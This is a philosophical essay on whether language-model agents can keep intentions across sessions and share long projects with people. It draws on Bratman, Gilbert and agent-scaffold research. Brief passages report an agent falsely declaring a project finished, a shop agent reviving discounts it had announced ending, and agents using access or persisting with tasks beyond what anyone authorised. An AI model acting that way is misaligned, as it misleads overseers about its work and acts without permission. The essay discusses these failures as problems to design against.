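An agent built on a language model usually has no such loop to preserve its intentions. Its scaffold stores text that each new session has to read and act on. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes what went wrong when Claude tried to build a web application over many sessions. Sometimes the agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. At other times, a later session saw how much was finished and declared the project complete.

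Anthropic's remedy begins with a setup session in which the agent writes a long list of features, marks each one as failing and starts a progress file. In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the code's change history, chooses one unfinished feature, tests its work and updates the records before the session ends. Its instructions allow it to change a feature's status but not to delete features from the list.

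Rao and Georgeff's proof allows an agent to believe falsely that it has finished, as in the premature declaration. However firmly an agent intends to finish, it will stop early if it thinks it already has. A list of 400 letters, each marked "not proofread", would protect the edition against this mistake better than any increase in the stability of the agent's intentions. The list would help less with the rule about writing to the family, which isn't a task to tick off and which summaries are especially likely to omit.

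Some standards for connecting agents to other software now include ways to resume work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews the field up to the end of August 2026 and compares two of these standards. The Model Context Protocol connects a model to tools. Since a revision in July 2026, its core has kept nothing between requests, but a tool can return a reference, called a handle, that the model passes back in a later call. Agent2Agent connects one agent to another, and the agent doing the work keeps a task with an identifier and a status. The task can pause for input and continue under the same identifier once the input arrives.

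Under Agent2Agent, an indexing agent could stop to ask the historian about a doubtful surname and resume the same task the next day. But if the scaffold loses the handle or the identifier, the agent may be unable to find work that still exists. Zhu and Cai also warn that a status of "completed" doesn't establish that the user's desired result was achieved.

None of these records can start a session, so a task set for a particular date still needs something to wake the agent. Some scaffolds use a heartbeat, which wakes the model at intervals so it can decide whether there is anything to do. According to *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026), such systems typically schedule only the next decision, so they have no separate place to keep several plans with different dates.

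### A queue of things to do later

Yang proposes a queue for conversational systems in which each future action has its own time, reason and status, so the system can postpone or cancel one without affecting the others. Suppose a user says she has an interview tomorrow, and the system plans to wish her luck in the morning. If she then writes that the interview has been cancelled, an ordinary timer will still send the message.

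The queue has two kinds of action. A "Send" action stores the words of a message and suits short delays. A "Reconsider" action stores a time and a purpose but no words, and suits delays of hours or days, after which a prepared message is likely to be out of date. When either action comes due, the model must review it in light of everything that has happened since it was queued before it can take effect.

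Ordinary code enforces this with three conditions. Let D be the actions that are now due, A the ones that the model accepts, and R the ones that it cancels, rewrites or reschedules. The software rejects the model's proposal unless

A ⊆ D, A ∩ R = ∅ and D ⊆ A ∪ R.

The model can accept only actions that are due, can't both accept and revise the same action, and can't ignore any due action. If a new message arrives while the model is thinking, the software discards the proposal and asks for another. A proposal that fails the checks changes nothing, and the actions remain in the queue for a later attempt.

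Yang cites Bratman and colleagues on why plans need to persist, but a rule requiring review before every action seems to remove much of what Bratman meant by stability. Under that rule, the agent working on the edition might ask before each letter whether the old spelling was still a good idea. How much stability is lost depends largely on what the review involves. The three conditions allow the agent either to check only that nothing important has changed and then go ahead, as Bratman would expect, or to weigh both spellings again.

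The queue reliably keeps a scheduled time for the agent to think about something, as prospective memory requires. In week eight, the agent would wake with the purpose "send the press a sample", even if no message had reminded it, and could then check whether the press had moved the date.

The design can force an action as well. Users can set a limit on how long the system may stay silent. Once that limit has passed, the software rejects any proposal that doesn't include a message, provided the rules on contact allow one. The model still chooses what to say. Yang has built a prototype and illustrates it with one example dialogue, which shows how the mechanism works but not how well a model would use it over several months.

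### Taking the plan away

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) moves more of the agent's commitment into code and reports measurements. The language model can only submit proposals in a fixed format, while a conventional program, the Executive, keeps all the agent's beliefs and plans. The Executive accepts a claim about how the world works only if the agent recorded a prediction before acting and the outcome matched. The model can't complete a goal just by reporting it done.

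The paper separates two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from later contexts, as when an agent no longer has the spelling agreement. In binding drift, the intention and the thing it concerns are both in the context, but the model fails to connect them, as when an agent has the agreement but applies it to the historian's introduction instead of the letters.

The design counters commitment drift with a stored plan, which the model consults before it acts. It counters binding drift by presenting each active goal together with the objects it concerns, always at the same place in the prompt. Arjmandi switched off each remedy separately while agents played games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, for 200 to 400 actions at a time. The table gives results from one game, with three runs for each of the first three versions.

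| Version | Binding errors | Plan abandoned | Runs that formed useful hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remedies on | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Goals no longer shown with their objects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| No stored plan | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 |
| Neither remedy | Undefined | Undefined | 0 of 4 |

Without the stored plan, the abandonment score went from its minimum to its maximum. This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can't keep a commitment by itself, because of how Arjmandi calculated the score. When the stored plan was off, the software worked out in the background which plan the full system would have adopted, and compared the agent's actions with that. The agent never saw this plan, so it couldn't have abandoned it in the ordinary sense.

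The result does show that the agent didn't arrive at the same plan afresh at each step. As with a choice between two equally good spellings, consistency depended on somebody storing the plan. To test whether the model could retain a commitment, Arjmandi would have had to show the model the plan once, remove it from later prompts, and see how long the agent kept to it. The score of 1.00 is also less precise than it looks, because it was defined for only two of the three runs.

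Binding errors stayed at zero because the Executive's code, not the model, works out which object an action has hit. A second game gave the same result. Arjmandi found and corrected an early bug in that code, which had credited clicks to the wrong object 96 times in one run. The bug made the agent appear to drift when it hadn't, so a fault in the scaffold can be mistaken for instability in the agent.

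The agents completed no levels in any of the 52 runs, and neither did the simpler agents used for comparison. Arjmandi acknowledges this and claims only to have measured how the mechanisms work. The Executive kept the agents to their plans, but the plans were never good enough to win. Similarly, if a scaffold kept the historian's agent to a bad rule for abbreviations, the agent would make the same mistake 400 times.

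### A shopkeeper's announcement

Project Vend is a better-known example from outside a simulation. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window. Customers talked it into offering discount codes. When one customer questioned the discounts because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced that it would end the codes, but it was reportedly offering them again within days.

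The announcement sounded like a future-directed intention, but the agent went back to giving discounts when the next customer asked for one. The relapse alone doesn't show whether the agent reconsidered under pressure from customers, drifted back to its old behavior, lost the decision from memory or had never made one.

In a later phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools, and added a second agent as chief executive. It also required the shopkeeper to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. A required check can help whichever explanation was right, because it applies to every sale and doesn't rely on the agent remembering what it announced. Because so much changed at once, improved results would not show that the agent had become better at keeping its own decisions.

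### Evidence over weeks and months

One shop is limited evidence, and few other trials have run as long. Zhu and Cai conclude that public evidence is "substantially stronger for completing bounded episodes than for managing obligations over weeks or months". Their critical review covers web agents, coding agents, robots and simulated societies, though it includes only selected studies.

Better scores on long tasks don't fill this gap. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Zhu and Cai point out that this measures difficulty and is little guide to how long anyone can safely leave the system unattended. An agent might finish an editor's week of work in one afternoon without ever facing an interruption, a change of mind or a new session.

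Succeeding repeatedly is also harder than succeeding once. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*ᵏ. If the historian's agent has a 99 per cent chance of obeying the rule about the family in each of 50 sessions, it will get through all 50 without a breach about 61 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per session, the figure is 8 per cent. Real failures may be less independent. For example, if a summary loses the rule in session 12, every later session is at risk.

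Zhu and Cai recommend asking what persists in a "long-term agent". One system may keep a conversation going, another may resume a task, and a third may store skills as reusable code, as the Minecraft agent Voyager does. The Generative Agents experiment gave 25 simulated townspeople memories and daily plans. Neither experiment shows that an agent will meet an obligation to a real person two months later.

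Zhu and Cai treat persistent permission to act as a separate danger from persistent memory. An agent that keeps its password for the family's archive may go on using it after the family no longer wants it to. They recommend that permissions expire unless someone renews them, and that users be able to revoke them and inspect what the agent did. In a July 2026 post on long-horizon models, OpenAI describes the general risk that an agent will persist with a task beyond what anyone authorised.

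### Whose stability it is

If the historian installs the program that rejects any letter in modern spelling, all 400 letters will come out in the old spelling, but it is debatable whether the agent will have kept its intention.

Zhu and Cai's definitions favour a generous answer. They describe an agentic system as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H is the harness (their word for the scaffold), E is the environment and U is the person or institution that delegates the work. They note that a change to the commands available to a coding agent can change its results while the weights stay the same. Reliability is therefore often a property of the system. If the agent is the model together with its scaffold, a filter in the scaffold is as much a part of it as Rosie's filter is of Rosie.

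But Rosie's filter removes incompatible options before deliberation, so Rosie never considers reasons for them. The checking program runs only at the end, when the model may already have compared the spellings, preferred the modern one and typed the whole letter. The program controls only the finished page and plays no part in the agent's planning.

A scaffold that loads the spelling note before each letter and each choice of software does more than the checking program, because the model can use the note in its planning. The historian could test how much the note and the program each contribute to the stability by turning off the program for ten letters and leaving the note in place. If the agent keeps typing "publick", the program was only a safeguard, but if it switches to "public", the spelling depended on the program.

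It also matters who introduced the checking program and why. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party is carrying out her own intention not to drive home. If the friend takes the keys without asking, she stays off the road because of the friend's intention. Similarly, an agent that proposed the program to help it keep the agreement would be carrying out its own decision. If the historian installed it because she expected the agent to give in, the stability comes mostly from her. Bratman's conjecture that designers may build in whatever strategy works best justifies her in doing so, but it doesn't make the agent's commitment any firmer.

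In either case the letters will look the same. The program doesn't check footnotes, so the difference may appear when the agent quotes letter 40 in one. If the agent is following the agreement, it will copy "publick" there too.

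## What a joint project requires of its partners

When the historian starts the glossary in week two, she is counting on the agent to keep the old spelling in all the remaining letters. If it stops, her glossary will explain words that no longer appear in the book. The agent's work also depends on her, because 400 accurate transcripts are of little use if she gives up the edition. Bratman's theory of shared intention describes this mutual dependence, and an AI partner may find the theory's requirements about time the hardest to meet.

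### Five conditions, three of them about time

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of two people who intend to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, and that they go partly because the other intends it too, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, lists the conditions from Bratman's book *Shared Agency* (2014). Applied to the edition, they are:

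1. **Intention.** The historian and the agent each intend that they produce the edition, through both their intentions and through detailed plans that fit together.
2. **Belief.** Each believes that they will produce it if both intentions last, and that each intention will last only if the other does.
3. **Interdependence.** The two intentions really do depend on each other in this way.
4. **Common knowledge.** All this is out in the open between them.
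5. **Mutual responsiveness.** They produce the edition by responding to each other's plans and actions as they go.

The first four conditions are meant to be enough for a shared intention, and the fifth concerns carrying it out. Over a ten-week project, these conditions require each partner's intention to last, each partner to expect the other's to last, and the persistence of each intention to depend partly on the other.

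Bratman mentions three things that could make two intentions depend on each other. The trip may be no fun alone, each traveller may need the other's help, or they may have exchanged promises. The historian depends on the agent in the second way, because she can't transcribe 400 letters alone in ten weeks. The agent's dependence on her is less certain. If it runs on a schedule every morning, it may go on transcribing after she abandons the edition in week four without telling it, whereas a human colleague would soon wonder why nobody was answering his questions. An AI partner's intention can therefore last too long as well as end too soon. To meet the condition, the agent would have to notice when she had dropped out, perhaps by taking several unanswered questions as a sign and pausing its work.

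Interdependence also helps Bratman answer an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Velleman. The objection is that people can intend only what they take to be up to them, but whether two people travel together is not up to either of them alone. Bratman replies that each traveller has enough control to intend that they both go if each can be confident that the other will keep intending the trip as long as she does, and partly because she does.

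If the historian expects the agent to have lost the plan by week six, and has no way to restore it, she can't sensibly intend that the two of them produce the edition. She can only intend to produce it herself with whatever help she can get. The agent's poor memory would then prevent her from having her half of the shared intention.

### Lunch with a forgetful friend

Partners care how readily each of them reconsiders plans, which is why Bratman is more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely reconsiders hers. He adds that this puts social pressure on people to be steady, presumably because others make fewer plans with those known to change their minds.

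His example concerns reconsideration, but people also miss lunches because they forget them. Suppose Anna and Bill each miss one lunch in five, Anna only because she forgets and Bill only because he talks himself out of going. A morning reminder would solve Anna's problem, but it might not help Bill, and could even make him worse by giving him another occasion to wonder whether he wants to go. The historian also needs to know why her agent is unreliable. If it forgets, she should improve its notes, but if it reconsiders too readily, she may need a different model or clearer conditions for reopening a decision.

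People learn a friend's habits over years, but the historian could learn something about her agent's habits in an afternoon. She could make 20 copies of its context, add the tired reader's complaint to each, and count the sessions in which the agent reopens the spelling decision. The result would apply only to that model in that scaffold, so she would have to repeat the test if the provider replaced the model.

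### The argument against AI partners

A critic could accept that an agent is pleasant and useful to work with for an afternoon but deny that anyone can share with it an intention that lasts ten weeks.

1. Two partners share an intention for the length of a project only if each has an intention that lasts for the length of the project.
2. A stateless system has no intentions between sessions.
3. So an AI system of this kind has no intention that lasts for the length of the project.
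4. So the historian and the AI share at most a series of short intentions, which the historian holds together.

Bratman's theory doesn't establish the first premise, because he claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether people could do so in some other way. Ludwig argues that the conditions about belief, interdependence and common knowledge are unnecessary. He imagines a group who form the right intentions because a great deal is at stake, though they have little confidence that they will succeed or that the others will persist. He thinks that if they succeed, they have acted together intentionally. He compares adding the other conditions to adding a condition that everyone in the group wear an orange hat, though he grants that the other conditions help keep the intentions stable.

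Ludwig's case weakens the requirement that partners expect each other's intentions to last. It does not show that a partner whose intention lapses can still share one, because he stipulates that the intentions in his group persist. So his argument does not refute the first premise. A historian who doubted that her agent's intention would last could still share an intention with it if the agent's part did last, but it would be unwise for her to start a glossary with it while she had that doubt.

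Ludwig also gives a reason not to apply the premise too strictly. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint a house by starting on opposite sides, but they misunderstand each other slightly and Jake starts some distance from where Sue expects. They still paint the house together. Likewise, three letters in modern spelling wouldn't show that the historian and the agent had stopped sharing an intention to print the old spelling.

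The second premise is true of a model that receives nothing from earlier sessions, but it is much less certain for an agent with records. The pause between sessions is not an obstacle by itself, because a note can serve as a retained intention if the agent finds it in later sessions and treats the matter as settled. Whether the premise holds depends on the scaffold and on how the model treats its notes, so the argument can't rule out AI partners in general.

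The last step is also weak because, even if each session had only its own short intention, the historian might not be the one who connects them. The agent may have written the notes, the scaffold may load them, and she may never have opened the file. The critic's description fits much better if she starts a new chat every morning and pastes in the instructions. Each session then intends what it does because she has told it to, and nothing yesterday's session decided constrains her today. These chats look more like the special cases Bratman mentions, in which one person can intend another's action because they are in a position to control it. He contrasts those cases with shared intention, in which each partner's intention supports the other's.

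A series of short shared intentions would still have some value. On Tuesday afternoon, the historian and a session could share the intention to transcribe letters 41 to 50, adjust to each other's suggestions and finish. But they couldn't divide up the planning of the book. If the session proposed a way to handle abbreviations in the index, only the historian would still be planning to use it in week eight.

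### A commitment that neither can cancel alone

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, rejects the first premise. In her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", and they can still do so after their individual intentions have gone. In her example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned realises it will be too much for him and privately decides to go only halfway. When someone asks Olive how far they are going, she says they intend to hike to the top, and Gilbert thinks she is right. Gilbert would say the same even if Olive had also secretly decided to stop.

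Another of her examples shows why. Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to shop, and halfway there Queenie announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that. She can personally decide to stop walking, but she needs Rom's agreement to cancel the shared intention or release herself from it, unless they had arranged beforehand that she could leave whenever she liked.

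These people change their minds rather than forget. But if Ned's decision to turn back leaves the shared intention in place, it is hard to see why forgetting would end it. On Gilbert's view, then, the partners could still intend to print the old spelling in week six even if the session working on letter 201 had no information about the agreement. When the historian said "We agreed on this", she would be holding her partner to an existing commitment rather than making a new request.

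That is an attractive description of what happens when one person reminds another, but it explains much less about letter 201, which would still come out in modern spelling. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, is drawn to Gilbert's view but suggests that when both people have privately lost their resolve, their binding commitment to each other seems to be the main thing left. That commitment can give the historian a reason to complain, but it can't lead the agent to write "publick" unless something brings it to the agent's attention.

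Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, argue that a joint commitment is not enough for a shared intention. In their example, volunteers agree to build a bridge for their government in wartime. In one version, they mean it at first but then learn that the war is unjust, and each secretly begins to lose equipment and mix the concrete badly while appearing to cooperate. The official in charge could truthfully report that the team has no shared intention to build the bridge. Kopec and Miller also find it hard to see why personal intentions would matter so much in forming a shared intention and so little afterwards.

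Many people would rightly distinguish a session that has lost a note from a saboteur. But Kopec and Miller are right that the historian needs to know whether the agent will do its part, and a commitment the agent doesn't know about is no evidence that it will. There is also no agreed everyday view to appeal to here. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) cites one set of experiments that found features of Gilbert's account in everyday thinking and another with apparently contrasting results.

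On Gilbert's account, a person can break a joint commitment with an agent that depends on its notes without the agent noticing. Suppose that in week six the historian comes to prefer modern spelling and quietly changes the file to say that the partners chose it in week one. The next session will accept this. By Gilbert's standard she has broken the commitment, because she needed her partner's agreement to change it, but only she knows. To respect the commitment, she would have to tell the new session what the old one agreed to, give it the reasons and ask it to agree to the change. Asking would also be practical, since the session might point out that half the index depends on the old spelling.

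Bratman would not count the historian's duty, if she has one, as part of the shared intention. He thinks obligations often accompany joint activity and sometimes help hold it together, but that people can share an intention without them. His example is a string quartet of Ayn Rand admirers who insist that they owe one another nothing but can still adjust to one another superbly. On his view, a forgetful agent fails as a partner mainly because it no longer plans with the historian, whether or not it has also broken an obligation.

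### Partners for an afternoon

In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow asks how much agents could do together if they had no lasting plans. He has in mind small children and some animals. To find an answer, he imagines a series of increasingly complex creatures. The simplest have beliefs and desires but take no interest in what others do. He then gives them desires about one another's behaviour, and later about one another's minds. Eventually two of these creatures can walk down Fifth Avenue, each wanting above all that they both walk, that each do so willingly, and that each respond to what the other wants, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

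Asarnow compares these creatures with two ordinary people in one of Bratman's examples, who meet on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and chat until one turns off at 59th. He argues that if those people are acting together, so are the creatures. One could object that desires change easily, so the creatures walk together only as long as their desires last. He answers by adding "volitions", which are short-lived decisions about what to do now or very soon. They reliably lead to action but don't raise questions about what to do next month.

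If he is right, an AI can be a real partner this afternoon even if it will forget everything tonight. This supports the more generous half of the critic's conclusion, that the historian and the AI can share a series of short activities, but it doesn't explain how to join those activities into a longer project. Asarnow says that creatures without plans can't organise a party together, let alone manage a corporation. Producing an edition over ten weeks is closer to organising a party than to taking a stroll, because it requires planning.

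The comparison with a language model is also inexact. His creatures can't plan far ahead, whereas a session may produce a good plan for the index in week eight, but the plan may be lost before then. Records could preserve that plan, but they wouldn't help a creature that couldn't make one.

### Policies that outlast the people who made them

Some organisations continue long projects after everyone who started them has left. When the editors of a large dictionary retire, their successors keep marking pronunciation the same way because the house rules require it. According to Butterfill, Bratman's 2022 book, *Shared and Institutional Agency*, explains small, informal activities through the connected attitudes of individuals but, roughly speaking, treats institutions as agents in their own right. To show how a group of people differs from a larger thing made up of them, Butterfill gives the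 example of protesters who form a barrier. If one protester leaves and another takes her place, the same barrier still blocks the entrance, although the group of people is different.

The historian could think of the edition as a small publishing house whose style sheet requires the old spelling. Each session is like a new member of staff who reads the style sheet on arrival, and forgetting is like staff turnover. The first premise of the critic's argument is then much weaker, because the policy belongs to the house and no member of staff needs to have held it since week one.

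However, a policy can persist in an organisation whose members don't care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical graduate student whose research the United States funds in order to win the space race. He does the research, teaches his students and hopes to pay his mortgage, but he has no interest in beating the Soviet Union. Similarly, a session could follow the style sheet without sharing the historian's aim of producing a good edition. The work would be well organised, but she might still be the only one pursuing that aim.

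Organisations also have procedures for changing their policies, which a shared folder usually lacks. If the historian wants this model to work, she needs to decide whether a session can alter the style sheet, whether she can do so alone, and where they record any changes. Otherwise the last session to edit the file sets policy for the whole project.

Butterfill thinks philosophers need not choose a single account of shared intention. Some philosophers treat a shared intention as one mental state that belongs to several people. Others assign it to a larger agent that the people make up, and others, like Bratman in his account of small-scale activity, build it from separate individual intentions. Butterfill argues that people can follow any of these accounts as a recipe. Two people with dishes to wash who have just read Bratman might form the intentions he describes, and even write them down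 to keep track. If the recipe really influences what they think and do, it is reasonable to accept that the account could be true of them.

The three accounts have different implications for a partner that forgets. If the historian and one particular session together have a single intention, it can't outlive that session, because Butterfill's "plural subject" consists only of its members. If the larger agent has the intention, it can persist while sessions come and go, as the protesters do. And if the intention consists of separate individual ones, it lasts only as long as each partner's does, which for the AI agent depends on the quality of its records.

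It would follow that the historian can partly choose what kind of partnership she has by how she organises the work. That is plausible, though Butterfill admits that his conclusion seems to set no limits. His own condition sets one. Writing "We are partners in this edition" in a file achieves nothing unless it changes the planning done in the sessions. He also contrasts people, who have a view of themselves that they can try to live up to, with bread dough, which rises without any perspective on what it is doing. Philosophers disagree about where a language model belongs between these two.

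### Three ways to set up the edition

The historian has to choose an arrangement before philosophers settle these questions. She could open a separate chat for every ten letters and paste in her instructions each time. She could use one long session for all 400 letters and let the scaffold compact the context when it fills up. Or she could use an agent with a notes file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session, and a schedule that starts the agent when a task is due.

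| Arrangement | Who or what carries the spelling decision | What the historian may rely on | What she must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chats | The historian, who restates it in every chat | Cooperation within one chat, as long as she has stated the decision | Her own instructions, and whether their wording has changed from one chat to the next |
| One long session | The context, and after compaction the summary | The original wording until the first compaction, and after that the finished letters as a pattern to copy | Each summary, above all for rules that leave no trace in the letters, and slow drift between summaries |
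| Records and scheduled waking | The notes file and the scaffold that loads it | The decision reaching every session, and dated tasks starting on time | Whether the notes are current, whether sessions follow them, and whether the agent should still be running |

One long session most resembles working with a person because the conversation never seems to stop, so it is easy to rely on too much. The historian knows that nothing will last between separate chats, so she doesn't count on the agent to remember. But during the long session, a compaction she never sees may remove the spelling decision, and the agent will sound just as familiar afterwards.

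Bratman's common-knowledge condition explains why a hidden compaction causes trouble. Partners need evidence of each other's intentions, and after the compaction the historian has less evidence than she thinks. The agent is no better placed, because it can't tell from the summary what was left out. A notes file can give both partners better evidence than two people usually have. The historian can't read a colleague's mind to find out whether he still means to keep the old spelling. But she can open the file and see what the agent's next session will receive, though she still has to find out whether the session will act on it.

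The third arrangement comes closest to Bratman's conditions, but it gives the historian an extra task. Unlike a chat, which ends when she closes it, a scheduled agent keeps working until somebody stops it. If she changes or abandons the project, she has to make sure the notes and the schedule change too.

The historian could also combine the arrangements by keeping a style sheet and pasting it into separate chats. Her wording would be consistent, and she would still control when work happens. However, she would lose the scheduled tasks and have to remember the sample for the press herself.

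### Who pays when the agent forgets

Suppose the agent does ten letters per session, so the edition takes 40 sessions, and it misses the spelling decision in one session in 20. The historian can expect two bad sessions, which produce 20 letters in modern spelling. At 15 minutes each, correcting them takes 5 hours. If she instead checks the first letter of every session, at 3 minutes a time, she spends 2 hours checking but can stop each bad session after one letter. Correcting those two letters takes half an hour, so her total falls from 5 hours to 2½.

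If fewer than about one session in 45 went wrong, checking would, on these figures, take more effort than it saved, and the historian could reasonably stop checking and rely on the agent for the spelling. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rule against writing to the family without permission, because a check after the email has gone out comes too late. For that rule, she should have the software require her approval, however good the agent's record is.

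In all these cases, the historian loses the time. A friend who forgets a lunch date also misses lunch, and may not be invited again. The session that used modern spelling has ended by the time she finds out, and the lapse brings no embarrassment to the next session, which may have no record of it. The social pressure that Bratman describes can still affect the company that supplies the agent, because customers may leave for a more reliable one. But that happens slowly, and only if customers notice the lapses and can tell whether the model, the scaffold or their own notes caused them.

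It is not always fair for the historian to bear the loss. Bratman explains many obligations between partners by the principle that people should live up to expectations they have intentionally created in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this principle to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. If the company advertised an assistant that remembers every decision, and the historian began her glossary because of that, the principle would apply to the company even if nobody can sensibly hold the agent to a promise. If she used separate chats and knew that they kept nothing, she created the expectation herself.

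Human partners forget things too, but they often make up for it in a way that matters to the person they have let down. Bratman suggests that someone who shares an intention may react with "oh darn it!" when he realises that he has failed to support his partner. When the historian reminds a human co-editor of the spelling decision, the co-editor may recall the discussion and then remember two other decisions from the same day. A new session can apologise and correct the letter, but it learns only what is in the reminder. It would have accepted a false reminder just as readily, unless its records showed otherwise.

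### Whether predictable behaviour is enough

For many purposes, the historian only needs to be able to predict that the agent will type "publick", whether or not it intends to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that a person can intend to work on his tan at the beach this afternoon if he can reasonably predict that it will be sunny. He can plan around the sun even though it has no intentions. Similarly, if the agent uses the old spelling in 98 per cent of sessions, the historian can start her glossary, even if the agent does so only because training gave the model that tendency.

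The encyclopedia raises the question of whether someone who merely predicts what her partners will do is really acting with them. Good friends can predict each other very well and are no less friends for it, so prediction itself doesn't seem to be the problem. A partner differs from something merely predictable, like the sun, by responding to the other person's needs. The sun won't come out earlier because a sunbather has to leave at three. But if a traveller intends that he and another person travel together, and knows that the other needs help with the luggage, Bratman says that this intention puts rational pressure on him to help.

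Kopec and Miller describe a case in which people respond to each other without having promised anything. A shop manager tells two strangers that each will win a gift certificate if they bring all the ingredients for an ice cream sundae to a checkout within 20 seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the shop. When the buzzer sounds, each runs to the side nearer her and glances back to check that the other is doing the same. They act together, but Kopec and Miller think neither would have had grounds to rebuke the other for leaving to do her own shopping. An AI partner could cooperate this way without being able to make binding commitments.

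Responsiveness also gives the historian more to rely on than regular behaviour does. She can use a pattern to predict what the agent will do if conditions stay much the same. But if the transcription software changes and can no longer handle the long "s" in old documents, the pattern gives her little idea of what will happen next. An agent that intends to print the letters in the writers' own spelling should look for another way to do it, or tell her that it can't. If it concludes that the plan has become a bad one, she can expect it to tell her before she spends another week writing glossary entries.

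She can test how far her agent responds in this way by changing her own part of the work. Suppose that in week five she decides to move the explanations of old words from the glossary into the footnotes, and mentions this once, without saying what it means for the agent. A merely predictable transcriber will keep producing letters in the old spelling, while a partner will also see that its footnotes now have to leave room for hers, write the change into the notes, and still leave room after the next memory reset.
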